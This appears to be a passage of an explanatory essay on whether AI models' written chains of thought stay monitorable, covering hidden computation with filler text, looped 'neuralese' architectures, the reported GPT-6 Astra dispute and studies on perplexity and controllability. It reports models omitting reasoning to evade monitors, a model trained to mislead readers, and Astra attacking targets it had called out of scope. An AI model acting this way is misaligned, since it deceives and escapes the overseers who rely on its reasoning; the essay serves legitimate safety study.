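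Duzan and Stickland then made the influence harder to process. They replaced a direct statement, such as that an airline's parent company had underpaid its workers, with a chain of facts. A short chain might say that one company operated the airline, that a second handled its baggage and other ground services, and that the second had paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, with their links scattered through the prompt. They checked that each model could connect the airline to the fine only by reasoning in writing. Six links were enough to ensure this for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15.

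For everyday choices, this raised the share of influences that the monitor caught from 12% to 51%. (The starting figure is lower than in the table because not every remark could become a chain.) The share rose most for Opus, from 6% to 76%, and barely changed for Grok 3 Mini, from 31% to 33%. It also changed little in the programming task, where the monitor already caught most cases.

This is probably the closest existing test of the hypothesis about Level 3.m, since following a 15-link chain should take a lot of reasoning about the influence itself. The result supports the general idea, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. One possible reason is that a model could write out the links between the companies and then justify its choice by the ticket price, so the reader would see the steps but not learn that they determined the choice. Some models may also have changed their choice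 without following the chain to the end.

The result also suggests that the amount of work needed to make written reasoning necessary will grow. A chain of six links would have required written reasoning from most of the models, but not from the two strongest Claude models. An influence rated at a high level today might be rated at Level 0 when the same test is run on a later model.

### Useful work on meaningless text

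A model can also calculate while it processes text unrelated to the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and made them answer immediately. In some runs, the researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them. The prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format.

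With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 percentage points on the nested problems. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points, but the researchers could not insert the filler directly for that model, so part of the gain may come from which attempts were compared. Some of the 13 models, such as GLM-5, did not clearly benefit. The filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden rule without becoming less accurate at multiplication.

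Filler may sometimes help for reasons other than giving the model room to calculate. In one test, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while it processed the filler, so the improvement can't have come from work on the question during that time. It might have come from a change in how the model distributes its attention, for example. In another test, which involved counting the variables in a piece of code, a simple program could predict the correct answer from the model's internal values more accurately with a useful kind of filler than without any. A monitor that reads internal values might therefore detect some work that leaves no evidence in the text.

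Attempts to train this ability mostly failed. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-235B strongly prefer certain kinds of filler, but using filler gave it no lasting advantage. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to make the model hide work on one question inside its written reasoning about another, but it always found an easier way to earn the reward.

A different reward did teach the model to mislead readers. It gave points for correct answers but deducted them if the original version of the model could reach the same answer from the reasoning. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue badly for a wrong one. The text was still readable, but the trained model had learned to give the first answer, while the original model followed the argument to the wrong one.

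The filler experiments expose a gap in the definition of Level 3.m, which counts the forward passes a model must spend on a factor but doesn't specify whether each pass needs the result of the one before. If the passes can run in parallel, a model could do the work while writing something unrelated, as Bürger and colleagues point out. Fixed filler can't help with a long series of dependent steps, because it can't record their results. A high level of necessity is therefore a much better reason to trust monitoring when the steps depend on one another.

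## Reasoning without written steps, September to December 2026

The more a model can work out before it produces each token, the less it has to write. Better pretraining may teach a model to do a step in fewer layers, or to recall a result it once had to calculate. A change of architecture can also give it more layers. In November 2026, two months after a public dispute over the design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that both better pretraining and architectural changes can improve how well a model reasons without writing.

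### How a looped transformer works

In an ordinary transformer, each token goes through the layers once, from bottom to top. A looped transformer, which is one with recurrent depth, repeats some of its layers before it writes anything. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with four layers that goes through the middle two three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

In a model with four layers, layer 1 takes in the latest token and passes a list of thousands of numbers to layer 2. Layer 2 changes the numbers and passes them to layer 3, which sends its result back to layer 2. After three passes through layers 2 and 3, the result goes to layer 4 and the model writes a token. The model has then done eight layers of work in sequence with the weights of only four. The numbers in the loop are not words, and nobody can yet read them reliably. Safety researchers call reasoning in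 this form "neuralese".

The depth of such a model is

depth = a + r · b + c

where a is the number of layers before the loop, b the number in the loop, r the number of times the model goes through them, and c the number after it. In the example, that is 1 + 3 · 2 + 1 = 8.

The hypothetical model described earlier had 100 layers, used four for each step, and needed at least 40 passes for a task of 1,000 dependent steps. Suppose its middle 60 layers run twice. Its depth is then 20 + 2 · 60 + 20 = 160, so it can do 40 steps in a pass and needs 25 passes. If those layers run three times, it needs 19. If they run 66 times, the depth reaches 4,000, and the model could do the whole task in one pass, without writing any intermediate tokens for people to read.

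In practice, this would be hard to achieve. Astral Codex Ten expects a repeated layer to help less than a new layer with its own weights, because the repeated layer applies the same knowledge again. Looping also takes computation. In the invented example, 25 passes through 160 layers and 40 passes through 100 layers both come to 4,000 layers, so looping saves no computation and leaves fewer tokens to read. On a fixed computing budget, more work per token means fewer tokens. Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, because models learned to reason partly from text in which people think in words.

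But developers can raise the number of loops without adding weights. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, gives the example of Huginn, an academic model whose developers trained it with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64. The post also notes that loop counts in academic models have not necessarily risen over the years.

How a looped model stores its earlier work also affects how long it can reason without readable text. In an ordinary transformer, information can return to the bottom layer only through a written token. A looped model would normally store separate values for each loop, which takes a lot of memory. A developer could save memory by keeping only the last loop's values and letting every loop read them. But then the first loop at one token could use what the last loop computed at the previous token. A long series of dependent steps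 could pass from token to token inside the model, even if the tokens were filler. Limiting the layers per token would then not limit the length of this reasoning.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

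Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which named architectures that reason in internal states as a threat to monitoring. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the same paper asked developers to report such changes.

Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture, which confirmed that Astra uses it. Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten explains the argument with made-up figures. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra reaches 180 by looping, Astra can do no more between tokens than an ordinary model with 180 layers. Developers had been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, without causing this kind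 of alarm.

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discussed the reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) and doesn't think looping hides anything by itself. Ordinary layers also compute in numbers that nobody can read as text. A model that does more of this computation per token may need fewer written steps, but Raschka expects the same effect from any increase in size, such as the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

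This is a good answer to the claim that loops are a new kind of danger, but it's less reassuring about monitoring. OpenAI's 2025 experiments found that larger models were generally harder to monitor than smaller ones of the same ability. If looping is equivalent to making a model larger, it should also make the model harder to monitor.

According to the forum post, several researchers also feared that OpenAI had started a race towards models with more and more recurrence. A twofold increase is modest, but a competitor might choose tenfold. On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. It covers both loops and agents that send each other internal states instead of text.

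If Pachocki's figure counts the layers for one token, it doesn't rule out the memory-saving design in which later tokens can use results from the end of the loop. Estimating the number of loops from the figure also requires guessing the depth of Astra's stack of layers. The forum post's guess of three or four loops assumes that the stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep. To reach twice GPT-4's depth, a stack half as deep would have to run four times, and one two-thirds as deep three times.

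| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information reported it, and OpenAI's researchers confirmed a limited use |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It has three or four loops | A guess in the forum post |
| It is harder to monitor than earlier models | OpenAI's system card |
| Recurrent depth made it harder to monitor | The critics' concern, which OpenAI rejects |

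No one disputes that monitorability fell. Gizmodo quotes the system card's phrase "substantial decrease". According to The Stack, the card says that Astra often writes shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and that more of them are empty or nearly empty. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026) describes successful simulated attacks in which Astra wrote only commands to its tools, even at the highest reasoning settings. A higher reasoning setting therefore does not ensure that a model will write out its reasoning.

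OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument from necessity implies the same limit, since a model can leave its written reasoning empty only if it can do the task without it. But the simulated attacks show that serious misbehaviour can also require little reasoning.

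In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many signs of serious misalignment from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. But if the people or models looking for these signs relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, Astra often wrote that certain targets were outside its task and then attacked them anyway, so its reasoning was still informative in those cases.

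In its system card, OpenAI rules out architecture as the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The Stack applies this statement to the fall in monitorability more generally, which would be a stronger claim. Even if a deeper architecture gives a model no more control over its wording, the model can still write less because it needs fewer steps. The best test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with loops and one without, and compare how much each writes on the same tasks.

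Pachocki addressed the wider problem on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who are listed first and second on the 2025 position paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (2026) reports that the three had raised concerns about whether the company's models could conceal their thinking. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

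### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and Korbak are among the authors, Korbak for work done before the dismissal. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

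In this comparison, the researchers used two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and controllability, rather than measuring it directly. For no-CoT capability, OpenAI published time horizons. A model's time horizon is usually the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Here the model has to do the task without writing out its reasoning. If its no-CoT horizon rises from one minute to five, a monitor can no longer count on seeing any written reasoning for tasks that take a person three minutes.

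Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could make chains of thought more controllable. OpenAI concludes that scaling up models will make them harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The two proxies correspond to different ways a monitor can fail. The model that follows a professor's hint can weigh the hint and choose option C before it writes anything, if it has enough no-CoT capability. If it has enough control over its reasoning, it can write about the merits of option C without mentioning the professor. A model with both abilities could do this even when the question itself is fairly hard.

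OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still write it out from habit, so no-CoT capability shows only what a model could leave out. Controllability has a similar weakness, since models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests, according to Инк. This agrees with Van Deventer and colleagues' finding that control over style and control over omission are separate skills. The study's forecast is therefore a judgment about where two related abilities are heading, and both could improve for some time before monitors caught less.

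Later models have so far moved in the direction OpenAI expects. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, reviewed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model evades chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Why reinforcement learning had opposite effects

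The November finding about reinforcement learning matches what OpenAI had seen with Astra, but in the March study, a small OLMo model's controllability fell as it trained on mathematics.

The results are compatible, because they come from very different training. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for right answers to mathematics problems gains nothing by varying how it writes, so it settles into a routine, such as always opening with "Okay". Training a leading model on many kinds of task could have the opposite effect if it often rewards following detailed instructions. The model may then learn to apply instructions more widely, including to its reasoning, even if the reasoning itself is never scored.

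No-CoT capability might also explain part of the difference, because only a model that can solve a problem without written steps can use its written reasoning to describe something unrelated, such as a desk by a window. If so, the same reinforcement learning could raise controllability in one model and lower it in another, depending on how much working each has to write. Comparing how well models follow instructions about style with how well they follow instructions to write about something else would help test this.

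Model-generated data could affect controllability more directly. METR's spring experiment raised controllability with only 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. A developer who trains a new model on large amounts of text from older ones might unintentionally include many such examples. The older models' final outputs follow instructions far more often than their reasoning does, so a new model trained on those outputs might learn to follow instructions in its reasoning too. The November result does not depend on this possible mechanism.

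Since the effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model, the tasks and the data, developers have to measure controllability during each large training run.

### Perplexity and unwritten steps

Perplexity may seem to have little to do with reasoning. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ_k log π(t_k | t_<k)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text. If the model gives each actual next token a high probability, the result is close to zero.

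People often write down results without the working. Suppose a document contains the sentence "37 boxes of 48 make 1,776". Giving the correct total a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the model's training loss, while giving it 90% adds only 0.1. To predict the total well, the model has to do the multiplication internally, because the text doesn't show it. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for internally doing the steps that people leave out. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is more neutral, since it rewards a right answer whether or not the model wrote out the steps.

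OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives log-perplexities for several generations of models on text kept out of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with a comparison of perplexity and overall ability, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

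| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pachocki reports that the newest models have gone below 0.8, and that one at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

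The table shows two ways to improve a model. From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose by 22 points while perplexity hardly changed. During that period, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length in writing, so a large part of the gain depended on text that a monitor could read. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but had less overall ability.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. This may help to explain why the monitoring results of 2025 looked so hopeful. During that period models became more capable mainly by writing more. In 2026, better pretraining began to reduce what they had to write. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was also changing its reinforcement learning and its data, which the November study links to controllability.

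On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented collected evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how capable the finished models built on it are without a chain of thought. draganover argues that lower perplexity consistently makes models more able to work without writing, and that changes such as recurrent depth can add to the effect. draganover asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

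Such a correlation doesn't by itself separate the effect of perplexity from that of size. Larger models usually predict text better, and they usually have more layers. If no-CoT capability improves as perplexity falls across increasingly large models, the extra layers might explain all of the improvement. OpenAI's 2025 experiment has the same problem, since its models grew deeper, wider and better at prediction together. Time is another confounder. As thezvi points out about perplexity and mathematical ability, almost everything about these models has been improving at once.

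To separate the effects of depth and better prediction, a developer could train several models with the same number of layers on different amounts of text. If the models trained on more text could do more reasoning steps in a single forward pass, that would show that better prediction reduces the need to write steps out, even at the same depth. A second comparison could use models with the same perplexity but different depths.

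If depth is the main cause, a developer could address the problem by keeping its models shallow and improving them in other ways. If better prediction is enough by itself, keeping models shallow would only delay the problem, because even a shallow model would learn to do more in each forward pass.

Comparisons of perplexity also depend on how a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model scores 0.91 per token on a 1,000-token passage, for a total of 910. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well would score 1.01 per token. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could partly be an artefact. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens would solve this, but companies would still have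 to agree on a test text. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

### Clearer text, and less of it

A better base model should have a stronger language prior. When log-perplexity falls from 0.91 to 0.80, the probability a model typically assigns to a 500-token human-written passage rises by a factor of e⁵⁵, or about 8 × 10²³. A better model should also produce less nonsense by accident. In the earlier example, a nonsensical token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 had a 63% chance of appearing somewhere in a 10,000-token chain of thought. If better pretraining reduced its probability to 1 in a million, the chance would be 1%.

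The KL penalty would also become stricter. With β at 0.1, a model that always wrote the nonsensical token at a given point would lose 0.92 in reward if the reference model gave that token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 1.38 if the probability were 1 in a million.

Both effects concern only what the model writes, and the same pretraining reduces how much it has to write. Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of problems with written reasoning and 60% without. Skipping the reasoning lowers its average reward by 0.35, so a bonus of 0.05 for short answers is too small to make skipping worthwhile. If better pretraining raises its accuracy without reasoning to 94%, skipping lowers the reward by only 0.01, and the same bonus is now enough to train the written reasoning away, even though the developer hasn't changed how answers are rewarded.

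A stronger language prior might add to this. People leave out steps they expect their readers to fill in, and a model that predicts human writing better will also predict those gaps better. Its reasoning could then resemble an expert's notes, written in good English but missing the most informative steps. Neither of the November study's proxies measures legibility, so the study doesn't show whether the remaining sentences are becoming clearer.

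Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as perplexity falls. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they have something like a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Such limits would help preserve models' need to write out their reasoning, as long as developers did not compensate by adding more loops.

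Kaplan accepts that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control over its reasoning than earlier Claude models. But he doubts that a limit on perplexity alone would work, because companies could rely more on reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall, though the figure may not apply to closed models. Kaplan warns that flawed rewards in the extra reinforcement learning could teach models to chase scores. The November study also found that reinforcement learning is one of two things that could increase controllability, so a limit meant to keep models dependent on their written reasoning could lead to training that gives them more control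 over what it contains.
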